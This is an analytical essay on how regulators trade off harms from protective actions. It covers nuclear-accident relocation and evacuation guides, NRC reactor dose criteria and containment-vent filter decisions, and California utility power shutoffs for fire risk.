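Q = G^(1 − ε) × X

Here G is average income per person, X is remaining life expectancy, and ε measures people's aversion to risk. Spending on safety lowers G and raises X, and a society should spend at most the amount that leaves Q unchanged. For a small gain in life expectancy, ΔX, and without discounting future years, that maximum is about G × ΔX / (1 − ε) per person. A safety measure's J-value is its actual cost divided by this maximum, so a value above 1 means the measure costs more than it is worth.

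Suppose that ε is 0.9 and that relocation would add three months to a person's life. The maximum justified spending is 0.25 / 0.1, or 2.5 years of average income. If moving and rehousing that person costs five years of income, J is 2 and the relocation fails the test. If the move itself shortens lives by more than the radiation would have, ΔX is negative and no spending is justified.

In *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi* (2017), Waddington, Thomas and colleagues concluded that the J-value method did not support relocating the roughly 160,000 people who moved away after Fukushima. At Chernobyl, it supported relocating between 26% and 62% of the roughly 115,000 people moved in 1986, but none of the 220,000 moved after 1990.

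These conclusions are about long-term relocation and rely on dose estimates that officials did not have in the first days. In March 2011 nobody knew whether the reactors would release far more radioactive material, or whether the wind would keep carrying most of it over the Pacific. Ordering people to leave could have been right on the evidence available, even if keeping them away for years was not.

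The J-value also leaves out much of what people care about. It includes lost years of life but not a thyroid cancer that a child survives, or a parent's fear of raising children on contaminated land. Including these would strengthen the case for relocation, while including the distress of losing a home and a community would weaken it. An average over the whole population is a poor guide to whether a particular 85-year-old should move.

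### Whose risk EPA had estimated

EPA's figure of 0.03 rem applies to a healthy person who drives 50 miles, stays away for four days and drives home. EPA noted that most evacuees use their own cars and find their own food and shelter. That describes most families reasonably well, but a care-home resident can do neither. EPA named separation from medical care as a danger in 1992 but then left it out of the calculation.

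The benefit of leaving is also smaller for older people, who are less likely to live long enough to develop a cancer from the radiation. EPA estimates that a dose of 25 rem would cause 9.1 premature deaths per 1,000 emergency workers in their twenties, with an average of 24 years of life lost per death. For workers in their fifties, it estimates 3.5 deaths per 1,000, with an average of 11 years lost per death. Multiplying these figures gives about 218 years of life lost per 1,000 younger workers and about 39 per 1,000 older ones. A care-home resident would typically have even less to gain from avoiding the dose.

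Sheltering can narrow the gap further. If a hospital building blocks 80% of the external radiation, evacuating patients before a projected 1 rem exposure avoids at most 0.2 rem of external dose, less than half of the 0.5 rem that EPA assumed.

Even for the general public, the traffic risk of an evacuation can be higher than everyday driving suggests. According to EPA, at least 106 people died as a direct result of the evacuation of Houston before Hurricane Rita in 2005, and an estimated two-thirds or more of the evacuees had not needed to leave. About 5 million people evacuated during that year's series of Gulf Coast hurricanes. At EPA's rate of 9 deaths per million people, their journeys would have caused about 45 deaths, fewer than half the number in Houston alone.

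Most large evacuations go better than that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined 50 evacuations of at least 1,000 people between 1990 and 2003 and found only one in which the evacuation itself caused deaths. Such a record can support a low estimate of average risk while providing little evidence about a rare evacuation with blocked roads, no electricity and hundreds of bedridden patients.

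Comparing evacuation with not acting gave a misleading answer because EPA had estimated the harm of evacuation for the wrong people. With figures for care-home residents, the same comparison favours sheltering them first and moving them once transport and care are ready. However, this requires separate estimates for each group, and analysts had little evidence to base them on until after a disaster.

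### Guidance since Fukushima

EPA puts more emphasis on sheltering in its 2017 manual. It tells officials to prefer sheltering whenever it protects people at least as well as evacuation, and says that sheltering followed by an informed evacuation may protect them best. The air inside a car soon becomes as contaminated as the air outside, so leaving while a short plume is passing can raise the dose. EPA also asks planners to prepare for people in institutions and those without transport, and to put medical stations at shelters that people use before an evacuation.

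The numbers for evacuation hardly changed. Officials should still act at 1 rem, and may still wait until 5 rem for people who are hard to move, or 10 rem if conditions are also hazardous. EPA kept the factor of five "in the absence of definitive information", although it now describes the deaths in Japan elsewhere in the manual. In June 2025, EPA's web page *Protective Action Guides (PAGs)* still offered the 2017 manual and said the manual incorporated lessons from Fukushima.

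The 2017 edition did lower the guide for potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. Officials should consider giving it out at a projected dose of 5 rem to a child's thyroid, compared with 25 rem to the thyroid in 1992. This guide can reflect the needs of the most sensitive group because the pills carry little risk for most people and officials can tell parents which children need them, whereas an evacuation order usually has to cover whole households.

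Japan has made larger changes for vulnerable groups. Under guidelines its Nuclear Regulation Authority first issued in 2012, patients and care-home residents who would be endangered by a hasty move should shelter in buildings with radiation protection until they can be moved safely. This applies even within 5 kilometres of a plant, where most people would leave first. In 2025, a review team at the authority proposed that officials decide after three days whether people can keep sheltering. The review began after the Noto earthquake of January 2024 wrecked houses and blocked roads near another nuclear plant. Sheltering is itself a fallback that depends on intact buildings, food and power.

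### The dispute over ordinary radiation limits

Critics object that the guides let the public receive doses far above ordinary limits. In 2017, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a US campaign group, compared a dose of 10,000 millirem (10 rem) with EPA's regulatory limits of 4 millirem for drinking water and 10 millirem for air pollution. At EPA's estimated rate of 1.16 cancers per 1,000 people per rem, one person in 86 would get cancer from 10 rem. EPA normally aims for a cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

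The 10 rem figure comes from a set of questions and answers for emergencies, in which EPA wrote that doses of 5 to 10 rem usually cause no harmful health effects. The normal guide for evacuating the general public is 1 rem, not 10. At the same cancer rate, 1 rem corresponds to about one extra cancer per 860 people. That is a tenth of the risk in PEER's example but more than ten times the upper end of EPA's usual range.

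Some of the roughly 5,000 comments EPA received on a draft of the new manual contained similar objections. EPA replied in its *Final Revision to the PAG Manual* (2016) that ordinary limits protect people from low doses over many years. The guides apply only when an accident has already pushed radiation above those limits, and they prompt officials to reduce the dose. EPA said the radiation risk avoided outweighs the risks of acting, such as traffic accidents, falls, anxiety and family separation.

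This answers the claim that the guides permit pollution, since a stricter limit would not remove radioactive material from the air. The argument is less convincing for people just below the dose that triggers evacuation. Someone with a projected dose of 0.9 rem may receive no instruction to leave. EPA's low estimate of traffic risk does not explain why a healthy person should stay. The explanation is the cost of evacuation and EPA's judgement about tolerable risk, and both can be challenged.

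The objection is stronger for drinking water, because a water emergency may last for months. EPA's guides recommend action at a projected dose of 100 millirem over a year for infants, children and pregnant or nursing women, and 500 millirem for everyone else. These are 25 and 125 times the ordinary limit of 4 millirem. EPA says they are doses to avoid in an emergency, not acceptable routine exposures. How much contaminated water people drink depends on how quickly the authorities can supply other water.

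EPA also notes that its dose projections are cautious by design. For example, the default calculation assumes that a person stands outdoors for all four days and that the radioactive material is in its most harmful form. Overestimating the dose errs on the side of safety when applying a dose limit, but in a comparison with not acting, it can make an evacuation look beneficial even if it would do more harm than the radiation. EPA acknowledges that overly cautious estimates may lead to unnecessary protective actions, and encourages analysts to replace the defaults with realistic figures once they have them.

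## Reference value or firm limit in reactor doses and containment venting

EPA's evacuation guides apply once an accident has begun. Before a US reactor can be built, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the proposed site and design against a much larger dose, 25 rem. In a footnote to the rule, the NRC says 25 rem is not an acceptable emergency dose for the public. Few regulators have stated so clearly that an approval threshold is not a permitted level of harm. This distinction is harder to apply to containment venting, in which operators deliberately release radioactive gas to prevent a larger release.

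### What the 25 rem test measures

The newest version of the test is in Part 53, a set of licensing rules for commercial reactors that the NRC published in March 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents* (2026), an applicant must analyse the accidents that the plant's safety systems have to handle and show that neither of two imaginary people would receive more than 25 rem:

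- One stands for any two hours on the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the plant's owner controls.
- The other stands on the outer edge of the low-population zone, a thinly populated area further out, for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

In the footnote, the NRC calls the figure a "reference value" for evaluating the plant's design, not an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

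In the traditional calculation, analysts assume that much of the core has melted and released radioactive material into the containment, and that the containment stays intact and leaks only at the rate its design allows. They work out how much material escapes, how the wind spreads it and what dose each person receives. If the calculated dose at the edge of the exclusion area is 40 rem, the applicant could halve the containment's leak rate, which would bring the dose to about 20 rem. The applicant could also add systems that wash radioactive material out of the air inside the containment, or choose a site with more land around it.

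The reference value is a firm limit for the applicant, because a design with a calculated dose of 26 rem fails, but it does not bind the crew in a real accident.

In *Voluntary Adoption of Revised Design Basis Accident Dose Criteria* (2025), the NRC gave a further reason not to read the reference value as a prediction. The analyses assume conditions that are credible but generally don't represent actual accident sequences. Analysts choose them to test the safety systems severely. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the core melted but the containment held, the highest estimated whole-body dose to any individual was about 0.1 rem, or 1/250 of the reference value.

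The calculation cannot justify venting, because it assumes that the containment stays closed apart from small leaks. An operator who vents opens the containment deliberately, so passing the 25 rem test is weak evidence of what the dose from venting would be.

### From the first reactors to Part 53

*10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (John Parillo, 2019) traces the number to the 1950s, when companies that wanted to build a reactor described the worst accident they considered credible and proposed their own acceptable dose. Their estimates varied widely, partly because the reactors differed but mostly because the engineers made different judgements. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set common values in section 100.11 of its rules: 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid, which absorbs radioactive iodine.

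The 25 rem value came from a US advisory council, which advised in 1959 that one accidental or emergency dose of that size in a lifetime could be disregarded in a radiation worker's exposure record. Parillo found no comparable source for the thyroid value and called it somewhat arbitrary, since the standards of the time would have suggested 150 rem. The values also had to fit sites that the commission had already approved. Officials intended the rule to last only until they could develop something better.

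A 1961 draft had stated the purpose more openly. Its first aim was to avoid serious injury to anyone off-site in an unlikely but credible accident. Its second was that, even in a worse accident, the number of people killed "should not be catastrophic". Several commenters objected to that wording, and the commission left the stated aims out of the final rule.

For new reactors, the NRC replaced the two doses in 1996 with a single value of 25 rem "total effective dose equivalent". This measure adds the doses to different organs, weighted by how much each contributes to the overall health risk. Existing plants could adopt it if they also updated their assumptions about the release. Part 53 keeps the same value and almost the same footnote, so the interim figure from 1962 is still in use.

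### The petition for 10 rem

Parillo, a senior reactor engineer at the NRC, tried for more than ten years to start a change from inside the agency before petitioning it as an individual in November 2019. He proposed letting plants choose a uniform value of 10 rem for the two off-site locations and the control room.

Parillo's main complaint was about how the rules balance protecting the public against protecting the plant's operators. They allow a calculated dose of 25 rem in two hours for a member of the public, but only 5 rem over a whole accident for someone in the control room. The NRC's staff believed the lower figure was meant to give operators a safe, comfortable place to work while they brought the accident under control. Most plants met it with little to spare. Parillo argued that designers might therefore concentrate on protecting the control room when they could do more good by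 reducing the release.

He also argued that 25 rem was hard to reconcile with the original aim of avoiding serious harm, especially to children and pregnant women. He wrote that 10 rem would be defensible because health guidance gave no reason to expect extra cancers below that dose. EPA's own estimates conflict with this claim, because at its rate one person in 86 would develop cancer from 10 rem. A lower value could still reduce harm without eliminating it, and many plants could already have met such a value without changing their analyses.

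The NRC received only three comments. One supported the petition, one opposed it and one was off topic. The opposing commenter knew of no plant owner who would use the new rule, and pointed out that changing a licence costs money for paperwork and training.

The NRC denied the petition in July 2025. It described both the 25 rem and 5 rem values as "figures-of-merit" for judging equipment, not as permitted exposures. It also cited the plants' other layers of protection, their large margins to the agency's goal for cancer deaths, and its long experience with the existing values. It agreed that a reference in the footnotes to an old handbook was dated, but saw no need to change it because the footnotes explain the rules and impose no requirements.

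The 25 rem value is a figure of merit, used only to judge designs, so it does not permit harm to the public. It can still be too lenient, because it determines how tight a containment must be and how far from the plant people live. The NRC answered this criticism by saying that existing plants are already safe enough, which is a judgement about the whole system of protection.

### How venting can reduce a release

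Venting matters most for boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments. The United States had 31 such reactors in 2013. A Mark I containment is one-eighth the size of a pressurised-water reactor's, the other common type, and a Mark II is one-sixth the size, according to a study cited in Occupational Health & Safety's *More Pressure Venting Improvements to Be Required for Some Nuclear Plants* (2013).

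These containments are small because they rely on water to absorb steam. The reactor sits in a chamber called the drywell. Pipes carry steam from there to a second chamber, the wetwell, where a pool condenses it. If cooling fails for long enough, the pool heats up and the pressure rises. Overheated fuel also reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which adds to the pressure and can explode if it leaks into the surrounding building.

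Opening a vent releases steam, heat and hydrogen before the containment breaks. If it broke, the crew would lose control of how much escaped and where. Radiation and heat in the building could also keep them from cooling the core, which would make the release even larger.

The harm depends on when and from where the crew vent. Before the fuel is damaged, the gas carries relatively little radioactive material, and venting lowers the pressure so that simple pumps can push water into the reactor. After the fuel melts, the gas carries far more radioactive material. Gas vented through the wetwell first passes through the pool, which traps part of that material, but gas vented directly from the drywell bypasses the pool.

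The water that crews pump in to cool melted fuel collects in the wetwell and can eventually flood the vent there, which is the cleaner route, leaving only the drywell vent. In a Mark II containment, molten fuel may also break pipes in the drywell floor, so that gas reaches the wetwell vent without passing through the water.

Waiting to vent also carries risks. US plant owners proposed strategies that could involve holding the containment at a higher pressure, or opening and closing the vent repeatedly, to keep more radioactive material inside. The NRC's staff warned in *Evaluation of Options*, its 2012 analysis of possible vent requirements, that high pressure could push hydrogen through the seals into neighbouring buildings. The trigger for venting is therefore a compromise between an early release that may be unnecessary and a late one that may be much worse.

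### Late venting at Fukushima

The plant's operators began to consider venting Unit 1 within an hour of losing all alternating-current power on 11 March 2011. They could not open the valves from the control room because some needed electricity and others needed compressed air. High radiation then made it dangerous to go to the valves and open them by hand.

The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012) attributed much of what followed to the delay in venting. High pressure kept crews from injecting coolant early. The fuel overheated, produced hydrogen and damaged the containments, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around Units 1, 3 and 4. The NRC wrote only that, with better access to the vents, the operators "may have been able" to lower the pressure earlier, which may have limited or prevented damage to the cores.

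The accident also showed that venting one reactor can endanger another. Unit 4 exploded even though its reactor held no fuel. Investigators think hydrogen from Unit 3 reached it through connected exhaust pipes. An analysis that counted only the radiation from a vented release would have left out this risk.

### Two orders with different justifications

The NRC's 2012 order EA-12-050 required owners of Mark I and Mark II reactors to have reliable "hardened" vents, which can carry pressurised gas out of the plant without leaking into the building. Many Mark I plants had installed such vents after 1989, but their reliability varied widely. The order was meant to help crews prevent core damage, not to control a release after the fuel had melted.

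The NRC justified this order as necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, the legal minimum for operating a plant. The NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. The requirement to have a vent is therefore close to a firm limit, although it applies to equipment and does not restrict the dose.

In June 2013 the NRC replaced the first order with EA-13-109, which required the vents to keep working after the fuel had melted, despite the heat, radiation and hydrogen. Because this addition went beyond adequate protection, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013) had to justify it differently, by showing a substantial gain in safety that was worth the cost. The agency acknowledged that venting after core damage could release radioactive material, but reasoned that a burst containment could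 release more, with no way to control it.

The NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-13-109* (2013) lists requirements for how the vent must work: protection against accidental opening, monitoring of the radioactivity in the gas, and equipment that can run the vent for at least 24 hours. The list does not include a cap on the dose from a release. Some vent designs use a rupture disk, a plate that bursts at a set pressure without power or an operator. The disk makes the vent more likely to open in time but also lets it open without anyone weighing the harm.

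Owners also had to provide a second vent, from the drywell, or make it unlikely that they would need one. One method in the NRC's *Compliance with Phase 2 of Order EA-13-109* (2015) is to pump in water at a controlled rate to cool the melted fuel without flooding the wetwell vent. A reference analysis assumed a flow of up to 500 gallons per minute, starting within eight hours of the loss of all other water supplies.

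### The four options and the price of a filter

Before the second order, the NRC's staff had given the commissioners four options in a paper called SECY-12-0157. The cost estimates were per reactor:

| Option | Requirement | Estimated cost of installation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the 2012 order unchanged | No additional cost |
| 2 | Make the vents work after core damage | $2 million |
| 3 | Add a filter to such a vent | $15 million |
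| 4 | Set a performance target and let each plant choose how to meet it | Between Options 2 and 3 |

Option 4 could combine sprays, the wetwell pool and, where necessary, a filter. The industry and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety preferred it, according to Kearney's *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (2012). The NRC staff thought it would take too long. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes the staff recommending filters as the option with the most regulatory certainty and the fastest results.

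To calculate the benefits, the staff estimated how much radiation each option would avoid in an average year, counting the low probability of an accident. They valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000 and added up the benefits over a plant's remaining 25 years, discounted at 3% a year:

benefit = dose avoided per year × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03

The last factor is about 17.6. A filtered vent would avoid 8.2 person-rem a year, so the staff valued its benefit to public health at 8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6, or about $290,000. They also counted damage to the plant, contaminated land and radiation doses to workers.

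| Per reactor | Vent without a filter | Vent with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Population dose avoided per year | 4.3 person-rem | 8.2 person-rem |
| Total benefit | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Total cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Net result, one accident in 50,000 reactor-years | −$1.3 million | −$14.8 million |
| Net result, one accident in 5,000 reactor-years | +$5.7 million | −$2.7 million |

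By the staff's best estimate, both kinds of vent cost more than they were worth. Adding a filter to a plain vent cost about 25 times the extra benefit. Even under HSE's tenfold test for the most serious tolerable risks, the operator could probably have refused the filter. If accidents were ten times as frequent, the ratio would fall to about 2.5, and the same test could require the filter.

Other assumptions mattered almost as much. If each person-rem were worth $4,000, a value the NRC was considering, the filter would yield a net gain of about $0.4 million at the higher accident frequency. In a pessimistic simulation, in which the pool and sprays trapped little, damage outside the plant reached $33 billion. At the best-estimate frequency, avoiding that damage would be worth $11.6 million per reactor, and the benefit to public health would add $5.6 million at $4,000 per person-rem. Together,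 these benefits would exceed the cost of the filter. Some commenters, however, expected filters to cost $30–45 million.

The calculation also left out some of the harm a filter could prevent. It considered one reactor at a time, although three had melted down at Fukushima. Its public health figure counted harm from radiation but not deaths caused by evacuation, even though a smaller release might mean fewer people had to evacuate. The staff listed both among the factors they could not quantify. They also thought officials would order venting with more confidence if they knew a filter would trap most of the radioactive material. A filter could therefore reduce harm by leading the crew to vent sooner as well as by cleaning the gas.

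### Why the commissioners did not require filters

In March 2013 the commissioners chose Option 2 and told the staff to study filtering strategies for a possible later rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Delays Action on Vent Plan, Directs Staff to Study Options* reported that the staff had a year for the technical evaluation. The final rule was due by March 2017, according to NucNet's *NRC to improve post Fukushima venting requirements for BWRs*. In August 2015 the commissioners ended that work without requiring filters.

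Reports of the 2013 vote differ. National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters* (2013) reported a 3–2 vote to defer the decision. *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reported that the commissioners voted 4–1 against an immediate order and that three of the four in the majority preferred to pursue filtering through a slower rulemaking.

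The fourth, Kristine Svinicki, had argued in 2012 that a US reactor would never need a filter because too many things would have to go wrong first, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question*. The group replied that the same failures would have to occur before anyone used an unfiltered vent, which she had voted to require. This reply is more convincing for the 2013 order, which required vents that would release gas from melted fuel, than for the 2012 order. Crews could use the 2012 vents before core damage, when a filter would add little.

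The staff's best estimate alone cannot justify the choice of Option 2, because by that estimate the costs of a plain vent also exceeded its benefits, by $1.3 million. The NRC called the vent cost-justified after considering other factors, mainly the high chance that the containment would fail after core damage. A study of one Mark I plant had put that chance at about 75%. The same factors supported a filter, but they had to make up for a shortfall of $14.8 million.

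### What other countries decided

According to *US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents* (Daly, 2013), Japan and much of Europe required vent filters by 2013, while US utilities called them unnecessary and expensive. Some foreign plants had installed them after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Sweden had fitted filtered vents to its reactors by the end of the 1980s. Its government required that a severe accident release no more than 0.1% of the radioactive caesium in a reactor core of a specified size. The limit was mainly meant to prevent caesium from contaminating land for decades.

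The NRC's staff did not count economic losses when judging adequate protection. They noted that evacuation and sheltering could keep the health risk low even if land was contaminated. The staff thought that if the agency had treated long-term contamination as something a plant must not cause, filters might have become part of adequate protection, and the NRC could then have required them regardless of cost.

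### The case for firm limits

Supporters of firm limits can argue that a reference value is easy to loosen, because nobody has promised to keep actual doses below it. A possible example from Parillo's history is the NRC's switch to a single 25 rem value in 1996, which dropped the separate 300 rem limit for the thyroid. US rules give the thyroid a weight of 0.03, so a release that affected only the thyroid could now give it a dose of about 830 rem (25 / 0.03) and still pass. Parillo concluded that new reactors face a less restrictive test than the earliest ones.

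But the change made the standard stricter for other accidents. An accident that just met both old values would count as 25 + 0.03 × 300, or 34 rem, and would now fail. The 25 rem figure has also stayed the same since 1962. This history shows how a change of units can loosen a standard for some accidents without attracting much attention, but it is weak evidence of a general upward drift.

A stronger reason is that the company seeking approval usually does the analysis. In the late 1970s, some people at the NRC worried that almost any site could pass the dose test if the calculation included enough safety equipment. A task force recommended fixed minimum distances between reactors and the public. Anyone can check a distance on a map, whereas a calculated dose depends on assumptions about leaks, filters and weather. The NRC proposed such a rule in 1992 but went back to dose calculations after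 many objections. Fixed distances would have given designers no credit for a better containment, but they would have protected people from mistakes in the analysis.

The venting decision also depended on the assumptions. Changing the assumed accident frequency by a factor of ten turned a plain vent from a loss into a gain, and the staff considered the frequency highly uncertain. A firm limit on the release, like Sweden's, depends less on that estimate because it applies however rare the accident is.

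The people at risk have also not agreed to the dose. The original 25 rem came from advice on radiation workers, who are trained and paid for a job with known risks. A child living near a reactor is neither trained nor paid to take the risk, and cannot refuse the dose once operators open the vent. Pilgrim Watch, a residents' group near a Mark I reactor in Massachusetts, asked the NRC for filters to protect "our families and property". Even if the population benefits on average, someone who is harmed can still object that a filter was available at a known price.

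### When a firm limit forbids the less harmful act

A firm limit can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, if it makes a crew keep a vent closed until the containment bursts. NRC staff estimated that the average population dose would be 10.2 person-rem per reactor-year with the vents required by the 2012 order, and 5.9 with vents that could also operate after core damage, even without a filter. A ban on deliberate releases of radioactive material would prevent that reduction.

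Supporters of firm limits can accept this and apply the limit earlier, when the owner still has a harmless alternative. A regulator can refuse to license a plant unless its vents would keep the release from a severe accident below a fixed amount. The owner can fit a filter, improve the containment or choose not to build. With a good enough filter, the crew could vent without breaking the rule, so the limit would cost money but wouldn't force them to risk a burst containment.

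This is harder to impose on existing plants. The owner may have to spend $15 million on a filter or shut down a reactor whose electricity people need. A design limit also can't cover every accident. If the filter fails, or the pressure rises faster than the designers assumed, the crew still have to compare the harm of venting with the harm of waiting, and the people downwind will have had no say.

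## Cutting off electricity to prevent fires or grid collapse

When a utility cuts off electricity, the harm comes from the missing service, so it grows for as long as the outage lasts. In California, utilities switch off power lines in dangerous fire weather, normally after a day or more of forecasts and calculations. Grid operators also disconnect customers when power plants cannot meet demand, because the shortage could make the whole network collapse. Engineers call this load shedding, and it may have to start within seconds.

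### Triggers for a fire shutoff

High winds can bring down live wires or blow branches onto them, and the sparks can start a fire that spreads quickly through dry vegetation. When California's utilities cut power to prevent such fires, they call it a public safety power shutoff.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, sets out its triggers in PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026). Its meteorologists first check minimum conditions, including sustained wind above 19 mph, relative humidity below 30% and very dry vegetation. Where the forecast meets all of them, any one of three further conditions can put a local line on the list:

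- The combined probability of a fault, a fire and a catastrophic spread exceeds a set score.
- Simulations show a fire spreading faster than 0.375 mph, with flames longer than 10 feet.
- Inspectors have reported a dangerous tree or faulty equipment that nobody has fixed yet.

For the first condition, PG&E estimates the chance of a fire from two models:

P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition | outage)

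It then combines the result with the probability that a fire, once started, would become catastrophic. The outage model uses data from about 650,000 past outages. The second condition leaves out the probability of a fault because PG&E uses it for rare causes that are hard to forecast, such as an animal touching a wire. Like the FAA's conditional cap, it is based on how bad a failure would be, however unlikely.

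Southern California Edison uses a fire index from 1 to 17 together with wind speed to decide when to shut off power, according to its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026). The index threshold is 13 in most areas but 11 on Catalina Island, where people have few ways to escape and firefighters have limited resources. The wind trigger usually starts from 31 mph sustained or 46 mph in gusts for bare wires, and from 40 or 58 mph if every wire on the circuit has a protective covering. The utility's *PSPS Decision making Technical Paper* describes the thresholds as a balance between the risk of a major fire and the harm to customers from losing power, so the utility has done some of this weighing before any particular storm.

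### Putting a fire and an outage on one scale

Under guidelines that the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), announced in 2021, utilities must weigh the public harm of cutting off power against the risk of harm from fires their lines could start if the power stays on, and use a shutoff only as a last resort (CPUC, 2021). CPUC's *Template for Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event and Lessons Learned Report* (2026) requires utilities to quantify the harm to customers and the public after each event and explain how they weighed it for each circuit, but it sets no maximum for that harm.

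PG&E makes the comparison with a ratio:

ratio = estimated harm of a wildfire / estimated harm of the shutoff

A ratio above 1 supports the shutoff. To estimate the wildfire's harm, PG&E simulates eight hours of spread, takes the largest number of people and buildings affected, and applies a death rate and a cost per building. For the shutoff's harm, it multiplies the number of customers by the minutes without power and applies a death rate per million customer-minutes. That rate comes from earlier shutoffs and large blackouts, such as those in New York in 2003 and after Hurricane Irma in 2017. PG&E then adds the value of the lost service, the cost of carrying out the shutoff and an estimated cost per customer.

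PG&E gives extra weight to some customers, including those in its Medical Baseline programme, which serves people who need electricity for medical reasons. In the formulas PG&E lists, this extra weight multiplies the lost service and the financial cost but not the estimated deaths. A person on a home ventilator therefore adds no more to the expected deaths than a healthy neighbour does. The death rate from past blackouts is an average that includes some people with medical equipment, but it will be too low for a district where many people depend on it. The EPA made a similar mistake when it applied the traffic risk of healthy drivers to care-home residents.

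The ratio may also overstate the case for a shutoff. The inputs PG&E lists for this tool do not include the probability that the line would start a fire. If the calculation omits that probability, it treats the fire as if it were as certain as the outage. The triggers screen out many low-risk lines beforehand, but a line can meet them based only on the severity of a simulated fire.

However, PG&E warns that an eight-hour simulation can greatly understate a fire that burns for days, so its lead meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below 1. The company officer who makes the decision considers the ratio but is not bound by it.

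### The shutoff of 15 July 2026

At 12:30 p.m. on 15 July 2026, PG&E decided to cut power in parts of the Bay Area, the Salinas Valley and the Santa Ynez mountains. It cut off 5,186 customers, where a customer is one account and may be a whole household or a business. Of these customers, 151 were in the Medical Baseline programme and 129 were critical facilities. The figure of 151 excludes people who depend on medical equipment but never enrolled.

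All 24 local circuits and one of the two long-distance lines in PG&E's plan had a ratio above 1. The other long-distance line served no customers directly and had no fire simulation data, but PG&E included it because of its connection to the first.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing probability could matter. It uses PG&E's customer count, an assumed outage of 20 hours for everyone and invented death rates, and it counts only deaths:

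- The shutoff costs 5,186 × 20 × 60, or about 6.2 million customer-minutes. At 0.01 deaths per million, that is 0.062 expected deaths.
- A simulated fire reaches 1,000 people and kills 1% of them, which makes 10 deaths.
- The ratio is 10 / 0.062, or about 160, and strongly supports the shutoff.
- If the lines had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting that fire, the expected deaths from leaving them on would be 0.01. The ratio would fall to 0.16, and the shutoff would do more harm than good.

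The break-even chance of a fire is about 1 in 160. A utility that leaves the actual chance of a fire out of its analysis cannot tell whether that chance is above or below the break-even level.

PG&E's crews inspected the lines before restoring power and found no wind damage or branches in the wires, although nearby gusts had reached 55 mph. The CPUC requires utilities to count such damage and branches because they are the best available evidence of what would have happened with the power on. Finding none makes it more likely that the shutoff was a spurious activation, but doesn't prove it, because a branch can strike a wire and fall away without leaving a trace. PG&E also had to decide from forecasts, and forecasters disagreed. One office of the National Weather Service had issued its highest routine fire-weather alert for the southern mountains, while two others decided against any alert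 for their areas.

Warnings do harm too. Later that month, Southern California Edison told 5,631 customers that they might lose power and then cut off 65, four of whom were in the Medical Baseline programme. The company accepts that an event can cause significant hardship even if the power stays on.

### Who pays for a shutoff

Critics say that utilities use shutoffs to move the cost of fire risk onto their customers. Under California law, a utility may have to pay for property burnt in a fire that its equipment started, even if it was not negligent, but customers mostly bear the losses from an outage. KSBY's *Who covers the costs of a Public Safety Power Shutoff?* describes a salon owner in Nipomo who closed for two days and a restaurant owner who lost the two busiest days of his week. PG&E doesn't charge for undelivered electricity, but it pays no credits for these outages because it cuts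 the power for safety. It offers eligible customers up to $300 towards a generator or battery.

The company that decides on a shutoff thus has more to lose from a fire than from an unnecessary outage. This gives it a reason to cut power too often, even if its engineers do every calculation honestly. But this criticism has limits, because a fire can kill people who have no stake in the company's finances, and a utility that kept the lines on to avoid complaints would put them at risk.

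In October 2026 PG&E cut power to nearly 70,000 customers, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026). *Fire Resources Prepositioned, Questions Raised About Minimal Winds* reports that schools closed and that a Tuolumne County supervisor wanted to see the weather data, since residents could feel little or no wind. PG&E replied that a calm town may get its power through lines in a windy area far away. That explains why the town lost power, but it doesn't show whether the fire risk on the distant line justified the shutoff.

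The regulator had already found that the utilities weighed harms inadequately in the shutoffs of late 2019. Lake County News' *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety* reports that CPUC ordered three utilities to give up revenue from electricity they do not sell during future shutoffs. The order applies until they show they have improved how they identify, weigh and report public harm. CPUC also penalised PG&E $106 million for breaking its guidelines in three shutoffs that autumn, according to CBS News' *State Regulators Fine PG&E $106 Million*.

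The revenue a company loses during a shutoff does little to change its incentives. If an average customer spends $7 a day on electricity, a one-day shutoff of 5,186 customers would cost the company about $36,000, far less than the price of one house lost to fire. A $106 million penalty is large enough to matter, but it punishes a company for breaking the guidelines and does not compensate customers each time they lose power.

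### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Southern California Edison's shutoff events fell from 12 in 2020 to 8 in 2023, then rose to 20 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. In October 2025, Alice Reynolds, then president of the CPUC, wrote to the company about the scope and length of its shutoffs, its poor notifications and how it had introduced new thresholds. In response, Southern California Edison's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Action Plan* (2026) promises stronger lines, better forecasts, more accurate notices and trials of drones and other equipment that could speed up restoration.

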